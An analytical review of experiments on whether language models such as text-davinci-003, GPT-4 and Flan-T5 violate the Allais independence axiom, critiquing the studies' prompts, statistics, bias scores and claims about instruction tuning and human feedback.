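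Random variation could also explain the result if the sample was small. Suppose text-davinci-003 took the risky option half the time in both decisions. With one answer to each question, 25% of experiments would then show the reverse violation. With ten answers to each question, about 14% of experiments would have a risky majority in the pair with the sure option and a safe majority in the matched pair. A few hundred answers to each question would be enough for the strong test of Echenique and Tserenjigmid, which compares majority choices. If the paper used the common-ratio form of the problem, noise is a more plausible explanation, because a noisy chooser that favours the gamble then commits more reverse violations than usual ones.

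According to the abstract, GPT's choices "structurally differ" from those of humans, which should warn developers who use language models to generate human-like data. The warning is sensible, but the conclusion is too strong for a result on one paradox. Groups of people sometimes switch in the reverse direction too, as in about a fifth of the common-consequence designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed. To show a structural difference, an experimenter would have to give people and the model the same problems across a range of payoffs and find that they switch in opposite directions on most of them.

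### Direct questions about the axiom

Around the same time, Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making*, asked the original ChatGPT about the axiom more directly. They stated a preference of their own and asked which of two bets they should take:

- The user prefers a watch to an egg. One bet gives a 50% chance of a watch and a 50% chance of a computer. The other gives a 50% chance of an egg and a 50% chance of a computer.
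- The user prefers an egg to a watch, and the two bets are the same as before.

In the axiom's notation, L is the watch, M is the egg, N is the computer and p is 0.5. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch to the user who preferred watches and the bet with the egg to the user who preferred eggs. Both answers obey the axiom. The watch bet came first in both prompts, so ChatGPT can't have got both right by always choosing the bet in the same position. It could have done so by finding the preferred item and recommending the bet that contained it.

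These questions are much easier than Allais's. Once the user has said that a watch is better than an egg, the watch bet is at least as good on every outcome and better on one, so stochastic dominance settles the choice. A person who commits the usual violation on Allais's problem would normally answer both questions correctly, and so would an agent with rank-dependent utility and any weighting curve. ChatGPT's success is therefore not evidence of how it would have answered the Allais problem, and it doesn't conflict with the reverse violation in text-davinci-003.

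The preference also belonged to the user, so ChatGPT had to apply it but did not need a preference of its own. More recent tests can have a similar limitation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice between their mixtures, but it instructs the model to act as a money-maximising agent.

ChatGPT's explanations were less convincing than its choices. In both answers, it called the chance of winning a computer a "bonus" of the bet it recommended. The other bet offered the same chance, so under the independence axiom the computer should not affect the choice. Tang and Kejriwal were generous to judge this reasoning consistent with the axiom.

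ChatGPT also reasoned wrongly about the shared prize in a test of transitivity. In the prompt, the user stated a preference for bet A over bet B and for bet B over bet C, where each bet combined a 50% chance of a computer with a 50% chance of a different item. When asked about A and C, ChatGPT replied that the user had no preference between them, because both offered a 50% chance of a computer. It reached the same conclusion with different items, even though it correctly noted that the user preferred a car to a television or an egg. A model that understood why shared outcomes don't matter should have ignored the computer and compared the other items.

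Tang and Kejriwal also found that ChatGPT made an elementary mistake about expected value. After it agreed that a watch usually costs more than an egg, it was asked about a fair coin toss in which the user would win a watch on heads and lose an egg on tails. It gave the expected gain from betting on heads as zero because the two outcomes were equally likely. With a $50 watch and a 30-cent egg, the expected gain is $24.85. The prompt is a little confusing because it fixes the payoffs before asking which side to bet on, but the arithmetic is still wrong.

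Each of these tests was a short conversation of a few prompts, and Tang and Kejriwal deliberately avoided statistical measures in what they called a pilot study. Their transcripts show errors that ChatGPT could make but don't measure how often it made them. Still, they make misreading a credible explanation for odd choices by models of that generation. If a model can treat equal probabilities as equal expected gains, it may answer an Allais problem without correctly working out what the gambles are worth. An experimenter would therefore need to check that the model understood each gamble before attributing a switch to its preferences.

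## GPT-4: no violation on the published problems

GPT-4 wrote out its working when it answered Allais-type problems, so its replies show whether it understood the gambles. In 2024, Nobandegani and colleagues gave gpt-4-0613 both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems at temperature 0. It chose the riskier option in all four decisions, so it didn't violate independence in either problem. OpenAI plans to remove this version from its API on October 23, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute, according to its *Deprecations* page.

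### The four replies

In every reply, GPT-4 calculated the expected value of each gamble and chose the one with the higher value. Gamble A was the riskier option every time.

| Decision | Gamble A | Gamble B | Lead of A | Remark about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, with a sure option | 0.66 × $2,400 + 0.33 × $2,500 = $2,409 | $2,400 for certain | $9 | yes |
| Common consequence, matched pair | 0.33 × $2,500 = $825 | 0.34 × $2,400 = $816 | $9 | no |
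| Common ratio, with a sure option | 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200 | $3,000 for certain | $200 | yes |
| Common ratio, matched pair | 0.2 × $4,000 = $800 | 0.25 × $3,000 = $750 | $50 | no |

The arithmetic is correct throughout. GPT-4 also included the 1% chance of nothing in the first decision, so it wasn't treating a 99% chance of winning as certain.

In the two decisions with a sure option, GPT-4 followed its calculation with a comment about risk. In the common-consequence problem, it wrote that someone "extremely risk-averse" might prefer the certain $2,400. In the common-ratio problem, it mentioned the 20% chance of winning nothing, then described itself as "more risk-tolerant" and still chose the option with the higher expected value. It made no such comment about the matched pairs, although gamble A is also more likely to pay nothing there (67% against 66% in one pair, 80% against 75% in the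 other).

The sure option therefore affected what GPT-4 wrote but not its choice. If the same thought sometimes led GPT-4 to choose the sure amount, it would produce the usual violation in those cases, but an experimenter would rarely see this at temperature 0. The replies also exaggerate how cautious someone would have to be to prefer the sure $2,400. The agent with square-root utility prefers it, and so did most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects.

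### The prompt and the number of runs

All four replies begin with "To make a rational decision". GPT-4 could be echoing the prompt, but Nobandegani and colleagues don't print the prompts for the gambles, so there is no way to tell. They also tested GPT-4 on the Ellsberg problem, in which some probabilities are unknown, and its two replies there open differently. One begins by referring to the information provided, and the other announces a choice. The two sets of prompts may have differed, or GPT-4 may have associated the word "rational" with gambles whose probabilities are all given.

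The wording matters because GPT-4 treated a rational decision as one that maximises expected value, which expected utility theory doesn't require. If the prompt did ask for a rational choice, the experiment measured what GPT-4 took "rational" to mean. Kahneman and Tversky asked their subjects which option they would prefer and told them there was no correct answer. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, when the median family's net income was about 3,000 a month, so 2,400 was most of a month's income. GPT-4 may therefore have been answering a different question from the one people answered, even though the numbers were the same.

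Nobandegani and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each problem either, but they say that the replies varied between runs, even at temperature 0, and that every reported choice was more frequent than chance in a binomial test (p < 0.01). If all the runs of a question agreed, reaching that threshold would take at least seven runs in a one-sided test, or eight in a two-sided one. A much weaker majority in a larger sample, such as 64 choices of gamble A in 100 runs, would also reach it.

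The test rules out random choice if the runs were independent. Repeated runs at temperature 0 are barely independent, and they can't reveal a bias towards the label A. Such a bias is an unlikely explanation, because each of GPT-4's choices follows from its calculations, but swapping the labels would easily have settled the question.

Knowing how often GPT-4 chose each option would also have helped. If GPT-4 made random errors when comparing the two values, it should make more mistakes when they differ by $9 than when they differ by $200. If it wrote down both figures and picked the larger, the size of the difference shouldn't matter.

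Nobandegani and colleagues considered running the problems at a temperature of about 1 and counting the choices. They decided against it because they also wanted to examine the reasoning, and checking hundreds of explanations for errors would have been hard. This concern is reasonable for the Ellsberg problem, where GPT-4 made mistakes in its argument, but less convincing for the Allais problems, where each explanation consists mainly of two expected values that a short program could check.

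### Expected value and human probability weighting

Nobandegani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "succeeds" in both forms of the Allais paradox, and point out that it did so by maximising expected value. Because that rule always satisfies independence, the replies contain no evidence of a separate commitment to the axiom. GPT-4 calculated each gamble from scratch and never mentioned that the two options shared a 66% chance of $2,400, or that one pair was a scaled-down version of the other.

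In the common-consequence problem, GPT-4 gave up a certain $2,400 for a gamble worth $9 more on average, a gain of less than 0.4%. That choice isn't irrational, but few people make it. GPT-4 gave the expected-value calculation as its reason.

The choices by themselves fit a wider range of preferences. Suppose an agent's utility function is u(x) = xᵃ, where a lower value of a means more risk aversion. The agent prefers the riskier option in both common-consequence decisions if a is above about 0.73, and in both common-ratio decisions if a is above about 0.78. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median estimate for people was 0.88, which *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) uses as a human baseline. An agent with that typical human curve that weighted outcomes by their actual probabilities would therefore have made the same four choices as GPT-4.

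What sets GPT-4 apart from people in these problems could thus be its treatment of probabilities more than its appetite for risk. Tversky and Kahneman described people's distortion of probabilities with the curve

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 leaves every probability unchanged. Their median for gains was γ = 0.61. With that value, an 80% chance counts as about 0.61, a 25% chance as 0.29 and a 20% chance as 0.26. If a = 0.88, the 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth only 0.78 times as much, in utility, as the sure $3,000. In the matched pair, the riskier option is worth 1.16 times as much as the safer one. The agent therefore commits the usual violation, and the same two parameters also produce it in the common-consequence problem.

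This calculation supports the choice of problems, because a model that weighted probabilities as the median person does, and made no random errors, would have shown the usual violation in both. GPT-4's consistency is therefore evidence against human-like weighting in the replies that Nobandegani and colleagues collected, though it does little to explain them.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, estimated the weighting curve more directly. They used 56 sets of gambles and looked for each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model treated as equally good. Each prompt paired a gamble with a list of sure amounts, and the model accepted or rejected each amount. A second list narrowed the range between the highest amount it rejected and the lowest it accepted. Ross and colleagues sampled each question 100 times and fitted the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman had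 used. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a preliminary check for switching from rejecting to accepting at a consistent point.

Neither model distorted probabilities for gains. Under the fitted formula, a probability p of winning x therefore has the value p × xᵃ. This is expected utility, so there should be no Allais violation whatever the value of a. This result agrees with the four replies and is based on a much broader set of gambles. However, a smooth curve fitted to many answers could still miss a small extra preference for certain outcomes, and Ross and colleagues didn't test matched pairs.

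They also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, and its choices did not move substantially closer to expected value. GPT-4 may therefore not need written reasoning to weigh gains consistently. This makes the wording of the Allais prompts a less likely explanation for the result, but doesn't rule it out, because the tasks were different.

For losses, GPT-4 was risk-averse, whereas people tend to seek risk, and GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do. So neither model followed expected value in general. Kahneman and Tversky's two problems involve only gains, the one area where both models treated probabilities accurately.

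GPT-4o, a later model, came even closer to expected value. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that it was risk-neutral when asked directly for its certainty equivalents. This method avoids the lists of sure amounts, which had caused unstable answers, especially for losses. But a model can answer such a question by calculating the average payoff, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as GPT-4's replies to the Allais problems.

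### Calculation or recall

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. Nobandegani and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have included the problems they used, which come from one of the best-known papers in behavioural economics. They propose that researchers first use new, unpublished cases to show the paradox in people, and then give those cases to GPT-4.

The best-known fact about these problems is that people typically take the sure option in the first decision and the gamble in the second. GPT-4 took the gamble when there was a sure option, so it was not simply copying the human result. It could still have learned from textbooks that a rational agent makes the same choice in both decisions, or seen the expected values worked out for these exact amounts, as they often are in discussions of the paradox. None of its replies mentions Allais or a paradox, but a model can reproduce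 familiar text without identifying its source.

The correct arithmetic doesn't distinguish these possibilities from a fresh calculation, because there was only one set of payoffs for each effect. In all four decisions, the option labelled A was riskier and had the largest prize and the higher expected value. Changing the $2,400 prizes to $2,430 would give the safer option the higher expected value in both common-consequence decisions, so a model that was calculating expected values should then choose it both times.

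Text-davinci-003 reportedly showed the reverse violation, but here too the difference from GPT-4 could come from the model, the instructions or the amount of reasoning before the answer. GPT-4 was the more capable model and also wrote out its calculations, which text-davinci-003 may not have done.

### What the result means for advice

Nobandegani and colleagues are interested in AI systems that help people make complex decisions, and they expect people to rely on these systems more as they improve. They mention uses in criminal justice, healthcare, education and social services. Their main proposal is to make the model's decisions more rational by putting principles of rational choice, such as independence and dominance, in the prompt and telling the model to respect them.

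The support for this proposal comes from the Ellsberg problem, which GPT-4 failed until the prompt included the principle that it could ignore events common to both options. It needed no such help with the Allais problems. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply a stated principle to a problem the principle was chosen to solve. An assistant in a hospital or a court would also have to recognise which principle applied, usually without exact probabilities.

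Consistency is also a low standard for advice. GPT-4's choices satisfy the axiom, but all four would be wrong for someone with square-root utility, who should take the safe option each time. A good assistant would first find out how much risk the user is willing to take.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 would not have adjusted well. When Ross and colleagues told it directly to be risk-averse, its valuations of gains changed only slightly, but a worked example of a risk-averse answer had a clearer effect. It also behaved differently when advising people of a certain age than when playing someone of that age. Its first-person choices in the Allais problems are therefore an unreliable guide to what it would have recommended to a user.

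## Instruction tuning and the preference for certainty

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003, the model with the reported reverse violation, switched strongly in the usual direction. Since both results concern the same model, the difference must come from the payoffs, the prompts or how the experimenters counted the answers.

Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases, including the certainty effect. In 2025, three of the four researchers published a follow-up that traced such biases mainly to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. The evidence that the certainty effect in particular comes from either stage is weak.

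### The lotteries and the bias score

Itzhak and colleagues use Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem as their printed example. The pair with the sure $3,000 is the treatment question, and the matched pair, with chances of 20% and 25%, is the control question. A typical prompt lists the two options and ends with "What is your choice?"

They generated 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts from three main templates, some of which express the chances in different ways. Prizes ranged from $2,400 to $5,000, and every question appeared with its options in both orders. The bias score is a difference between two shares:

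bias score = share choosing the safe option in treatment − share choosing it in control.

A score of 1 means the model always takes the safe option when its payoff is certain and never takes it otherwise. A negative score means the model takes the safe option less often when its payoff is certain. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects would score 0.45 on the common-ratio problem, because 80% of them took the sure $3,000 and 35% took a 25% chance of $3,000. They would score 0.65 on the common-consequence problem.

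The treatment set is 50% larger than the control set, so the two may contain different mixes of prizes or wordings, and part of a score could reflect that difference. Reporting the score for each matched pair would have removed this doubt.

### Whether the pairs test independence

The printed example is a true common-ratio pair, so a switch between its two questions would violate independence.

Elsewhere, however, Itzhak and colleagues describe a different change, in which the riskier option stays the same and the safer gamble becomes a sure payment of its expected value. Applied to the control question above, this would offer a 20% chance of $4,000 against a sure $750. Someone with the utility function u(x) = x^0.9 values the 20% chance of $4,000 at 349, the 25% chance of $3,000 at 337 and the sure $750 at 387. This person chooses the 20% chance of $4,000 in the control question and the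 sure payment in the other, without violating any axiom. A switch between such questions would show only ordinary risk aversion.

The range of prizes suggests that the description is loose and the example is accurate. A sure $750 would fall well below the minimum of $2,400. A control gamble with a prize of at most $5,000 would need at least a 48% chance of winning for its expected value to equal a sure payment of $2,400 or more, far above the 25% in the example. Itzhak and colleagues also say they kept close to the prizes and probabilities of the original research. The $2,400 prize probably comes from Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, which also tests independence.

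They also call the option with the higher expected value the rational choice. Expected utility theory doesn't require a risk-averse agent to choose that option, so a model that always gambles is no more rational than one that always plays safe. The mistake has little effect on the score, though, because the score measures a change of choice. An agent that plays safe both times scores 0, as does one that gambles both times. A high score on common-ratio pairs is therefore still evidence of a violation in the same direction as the human one.

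### The scores of base and tuned models

The models without a prior example in the prompt scored as follows.

| Model | Training | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | base model | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning | 0.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction tuning and human feedback | 0.67 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | base model | 0.09 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | instruction tuning | 0.17 |
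| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | tuned, with no public base model | 0.23 |

Every score except base GPT-3's differs significantly from zero, but the two model families differ greatly in how strongly they support the claim about tuning. Flan-T5 has the best-documented training of the tuned models, but its score does not differ significantly from T5's.

The GPT-3 comparison has a more basic problem, which is that base GPT-3 chose the first option in every prompt. The safe option came first in half the prompts, so the model chose it half the time in both conditions, and its score had to be 0.00. The score is therefore not evidence for or against a preference for certainty.

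Base models often respond to a question with more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of using the models' written replies. They divided each probability by the same answer's probability when the prompt was only "Answer:". This correction removes a general bias toward one answer, but GPT-3 still always chose the first answer. For the tuned models, they read the choice from the generated text, and they report similar results from a smaller test that scored these models by probability.

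The order of the options also makes the result for text-davinci-002 hard to interpret. This model chose the first option in 87% of control prompts and 64% of treatment prompts. Each question appeared in both orders, so the model must have chosen the first option both times in at least 74% of the control questions. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser leans towards the safe option and also has a fixed bias towards whichever option comes first. In the treatment question, the difference in utility may be large enough to outweigh this bias, so the agent always chooses the safe option. In the control question, the difference is only a quarter as large, so the bias may determine the choice, and the agent chooses the safe option only when it comes first, which is half the time. The agent would then score 0.5 without any change of preference.

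Adding logistic random error to such a bias cannot raise the score above 0.5 either. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.67, which is above that limit. It must have chosen the safe option in at least 67% of treatment prompts and at most 33% of control prompts, so its majority choice differed between the two sets. Unless the sets contain very different lotteries, this is good evidence of the usual violation.

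Even this score depended on the prompt. It fell to 0.43 when Itzhak and colleagues added one unrelated question and its answer before the test question, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. They chose such examples to show the model the format without teaching it a preference about gambles. The decrease is more than a third of the original score, though they call it small.

In the 2024 journal version, Itzhak and colleagues added the base model Mistral-7B, which scored 0.03 without examples in the prompt and 0.31 with a few. Instruction tuning could hardly have produced a preference that appears in a base model once examples show it how to answer. However, examples made no significant difference to base GPT-3 or T5, so a base model's low score can be hard to interpret even when the prompt includes them.

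### GPT-4 and gambles without a sure option

GPT-4's score of 0.23 appears to conflict with the consistent answers that Nobandegani and colleagues collected from a slightly later version, which wrote out the expected values before choosing. Itzhak and colleagues excluded the roughly 17% of GPT-4's replies that made no clear choice. Some of these replies began to work out expected utilities step by step, and the researchers acknowledged that such a calculation avoids any possibility of bias. Counting all the excluded replies as consistent would lower the score to about 0.19, if they were spread evenly over the two conditions.

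The remaining replies don't look like an expected-value calculation with occasional mistakes, since that would produce more reverse violations than usual ones on common-ratio pairs. GPT-4 may have responded differently to the sure option when it answered without calculating. With an example in the prompt, it gave clear answers but still scored 0.20. The tests also used different model versions and prompts, so the calculation is only the most plausible explanation.

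Itzhak and colleagues also ran a common-ratio test in which neither option was certain. It was based on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people prefer the smaller, likelier prize when the chances of winning are substantial and the larger prize when they are tiny. The prizes and the ratio between the two chances stayed the same, but the chances fell from above 10% to below 1%. The models scored lower on this test than on the certainty effect, which is some evidence that the sure payment itself contributed to the higher scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the options here had equal expected values, so calculating them would not favor either option.

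### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing one base model with one tuned version can't show whether the tuning data caused a difference between them. The tuned model might have behaved the same way after training on other data, or differently after a second run on the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested both possibilities in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

The experimenters started from two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data. The tuned version of OLMo had been trained on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and the tuned version of T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The experimenters trained each base model on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training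 examples and the starting values of the new parameters, for 12 tuned models in total.

To save computing power, the researchers reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. For each base model tuned on its own dataset, they checked that the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was at least 85% of the original tuned model's improvement.

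They then measured 32 biases, including the certainty effect, and represented each model by its list of scores. If the tuning data determine the biases, models with the same data should have similar lists. If pretraining determines them, models with the same base should. One of their measures, the silhouette score, gives each model the value

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the models in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean clearer groups.

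Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data, and other measures showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore mattered more than tuning data, but both averages are low, so even models with the same base differed considerably. Fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by other developers gave similar results, with 0.096 for base model and 0.014 for tuning data. This second comparison used only six models, but it helps to answer the objection that LoRA might favour pretraining because it leaves most of the base model in place.

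Itzhak and colleagues conclude on the project's page that fine-tuning "surfaced, not introduced" the biases. Cross-tuning can't establish this, because it compares two sets of tuning data and would miss any effect they share. The effects attributed to pretraining could also come from other differences between OLMo and T5, including their architecture and size.

### The certainty effect in the follow-up

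These models were chosen partly because the certainty effect differed in direction between the original tuned versions. After tuning, OLMo's score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. OLMo's result already contradicts the idea that instruction tuning always creates a preference for certainty. The 12 new models scored as follows.

| Base model | Tuning data | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
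|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

OLMo with its own dataset ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 across seeds, so changing the seed could reverse the direction. Its mean of 0.00 does not reproduce the original version's −0.13. The opposite directions that made OLMo and T5 useful for the experiment may partly have been due to chance in one training run.

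Itzhak and colleagues note that most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive after cross-tuning. This is true of four of six models in each case, but several scores are too close to zero to have a clear direction, so the averages are more informative. The OLMo models average −0.04 and the T5 models 0.09, whereas the averages by dataset are 0.03 for Tulu-2 and 0.02 for Flan. The base model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of data. With only 12 models, the difference between OLMo and T5 could still be chance (t-test, p ≈ 0.08).

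The same figures suggest that tuning had little effect on average. T5 scored 0.09 before tuning, the same as the average of its six tuned versions, and OLMo's average moved only from 0.00 to −0.04, though individual runs varied much more. The rise of 0.08 from T5 to Flan-T5, which the earlier study counted as amplification, is well within the variation between seeds.

The wider clustering results add little on this point because the certainty effect was only one of 32 entries in the lists of scores. The more detailed analysis used separate scores for each scenario and left the effect out. The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral used that analysis, so it provides no evidence about the effect.

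None of this explains text-davinci-003's score of 0.67. Both experiments tuned models on datasets of examples, without a stage of human feedback. The largest increase in the earlier study came between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, when OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two models' training to rule out other differences, and Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether feedback alone caused the increase.

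### How training could teach a preference for certainty

Training on human-written examples makes a model more likely to give similar answers. If the examples show people taking guaranteed payments, or recommending them, the model could learn to do the same. To produce the usual Allais violation, it would have to learn a preference for certainty itself. General caution would lead it to choose the safer gamble in both pairs, which is consistent with the independence axiom. A preference for options described as certain would change its choice only in the pair that includes one.

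Human feedback could have a stronger effect, and some researchers have conjectured that it makes larger models' preferences more human-like. In the usual procedure, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the reward model uses the logistic formula, and 80% of people prefer the safe answer, that answer earns ln 4, or about 1.39, more than the risky one. Ideal training multiplies the model's earlier odds of giving the safe answer by

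e^(d/β),

where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Training on human feedback can exaggerate a human tendency. Suppose the model starts out indifferent, β is 0.5, and the people giving feedback choose as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. The model would then take the safe option 94% of the time when it is certain and 22% of the time in the matched pair. Its bias score would be 0.72, against 0.45 for the people who trained it. With β at 1, it would reproduce their choices exactly. Feedback could therefore produce a score like that of text-davinci-003, if people judged answers about lotteries or the model generalised from similar judgments.

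Evidence from written language supports part of this account. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident expressions 0.82 and statements expressing doubt −1.86. Models trained with human feedback also used more confident expressions than doubtful ones, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. The human raters were biased against doubt but did not prefer confident wording, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected.

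A similar dislike of uncertainty could favour sure payments over gambles. But avoiding the word "perhaps" is a matter of style, and a model can confidently recommend a risky bet. The result shows how feedback can change the way a model expresses uncertainty, but not whether it also changes the model's choices between payoffs.

Other evidence suggests that tuning does not make models' biases more human-like in general. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested versions of Llama 2 on survey questions with changes in wording that are known to influence people. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on the models' responses to these changes, and the versions trained with human feedback responded less than the base models did. The feedback-trained versions responded more to changes that were not meant to bias the answer, with effects 81% larger on average where both they and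 the base models showed significant effects. Human feedback thus made these models less like people in both respects, though the survey questions did not involve a choice between a sure payment and a gamble.

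## Two test batteries that report human-like choices

In a 2025 preprint, Puutio and Do gave four language models Allais-type lotteries and reported that the models violated independence 36% of the time on average. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that newer and larger models answered questions about preferences more like people do. Neither result is good evidence that the models violate independence in the way people usually do. Random switching could produce the 36% rate, and none of Bini and colleagues' questions tests the independence axiom.

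### A violation rate without a direction

Puutio and Do collected 1,600 replies from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call "GPT-Mini". Besides the lotteries, they tested whether the models discounted future rewards consistently, whether their answers changed when the same outcome was worded as a gain or a loss, and whether they cooperated in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting. Violation rates averaged 36% for independence, 34% for time, 33% for framing and 32% for cooperation. The abstract describes these rates as close to human laboratory data but doesn't give the lotteries, the definition of a violation, the rates for each model or the direction of the switches.

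If a violation means any change between the safe and the risky option, a model with no systematic violation can reach 36%. Suppose it picks the safe option 76% of the time in each problem and its two answers are independent. It then gives different answers in

2 × 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 36%

of pairs, half of them in each direction. Very different behaviour can produce the same total.

| Behaviour | Usual violations | Reverse violations |
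|---|---|---|
| Safe 76% of the time in both problems | 18% | 18% |
| Always safe when that option is certain, risky 36% of the time in the matched pair | 36% | 0% |
| Always risky against a certain option, safe 36% of the time in the matched pair | 0% | 36% |

The size of the total does reveal something about the majority choice. Let s be the share of risky choices when there is a sure option, and t the share in the matched pair. With independent answers, the rate of switching is

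s(1 − t) + t(1 − s) = ½ − 2(s − ½)(t − ½).

If the majority choice changes between the problems, one share is above a half and the other is below it, so the product is negative and the switching rate is above 50%. A single model that switches in 36% of pairs therefore has the same majority choice in both problems and shows no violation under the strong test of Echenique and Tserenjigmid.

This reasoning may not apply to every model in the battery, because 36% is an average. One model that switched every time and three that switched in about 15% of pairs would give the same figure. The formula also fails if a model answered both problems in one reply, because its first answer could then influence its second.

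The resemblance to human data is weak evidence too, because human rates depend heavily on the payoffs and wording. Four such different tests also produced nearly the same rate, which is odd. If the replies were spread evenly, each test had 400, and chance could explain the difference between 32% and 36%. A common source of inconsistency, such as random variation, would explain the similar rates more simply than four separate human biases of equal strength. The rates for each model would help to settle this, because models that differ widely can still produce similar averages.

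### Next-token prediction as a cause

Puutio and Do conclude from the similarity between models that such irrationality is "an emergent feature of next-token prediction objectives". Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because the developers also tuned all four models to answer users and probably trained them on much of the same text. Three of the four appear to come from OpenAI. GPT-4, which was first trained on the same objective, made consistent choices in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

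A model that predicts human answers could be inconsistent even without any human bias to copy. Suppose 76% of the people who write about gambles always play safe and the other 24% always take the risk, so none of them violates the axiom. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would choose the safe option 76% of the time in each problem. If it were asked the two questions in separate conversations, it would switch between safe and risky in 36% of pairs. If both questions came in one conversation, the first answer would reveal which kind of person was writing, and the model would never switch. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the questions both ways and comparing the results.

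A model could also learn the usual violation from text in which people describe making it. The text would then be as much a cause as the training objective, because a model trained with the same objective on text by consistent expected-utility maximisers would learn to choose consistently.

Evidence on another axiom, transitivity, suggests that later training matters. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in versions tuned for chat or instructions, so next-token prediction alone did not produce detectable violations in the base versions. The result may not hold for independence, because an agent can satisfy one axiom and violate the other.

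### What the six preference questions test

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models, three from each of four families, six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. They list the models' release years.

| Family | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Claude | Claude 2 (2023) | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) |
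| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B (2023) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Llama 3 70B (2024) |

They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. When a question had two scenarios, they put both in the same prompt and told the model to treat them separately. They classified each reply as rational, human-like (the irrational answer people give most often) or other. The four larger models gave these shares of human-like answers to the preference questions.

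| Question | What it tests | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | framing as gains or losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | one bet with a possible loss | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | tiny chances of a large gain or loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing | framing of a price reduction | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
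| Ambiguity aversion | unknown probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | time | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

None of these is a common-consequence or common-ratio pair. The question on diminishing sensitivity has two scenarios. In one, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios leave the model with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. People usually take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss. That switch conflicts with expected utility over final wealth, but the question tests framing, not independence. An agent that violated independence in the Allais problem would still answer both scenarios alike if it considered only the final amounts.

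The loss-aversion question offers a 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. A single decision can't reveal an independence violation, and refusing isn't always irrational. Someone with logarithmic utility should accept only if their total wealth is above $1,100.

The question on probability weighting looks closer to the Allais problem, but no combination of answers to it can violate independence. One scenario offers a 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, and the other a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $5. People usually gamble for the gain and accept the small loss. An expected-utility maximiser could do the same, for example with utilities of 1 for $5, 2,000 for $5,000, −1 for losing $5 and −2,000 for losing $5,000. Because the two scenarios involve different amounts, every combination of answers fits some utility function.

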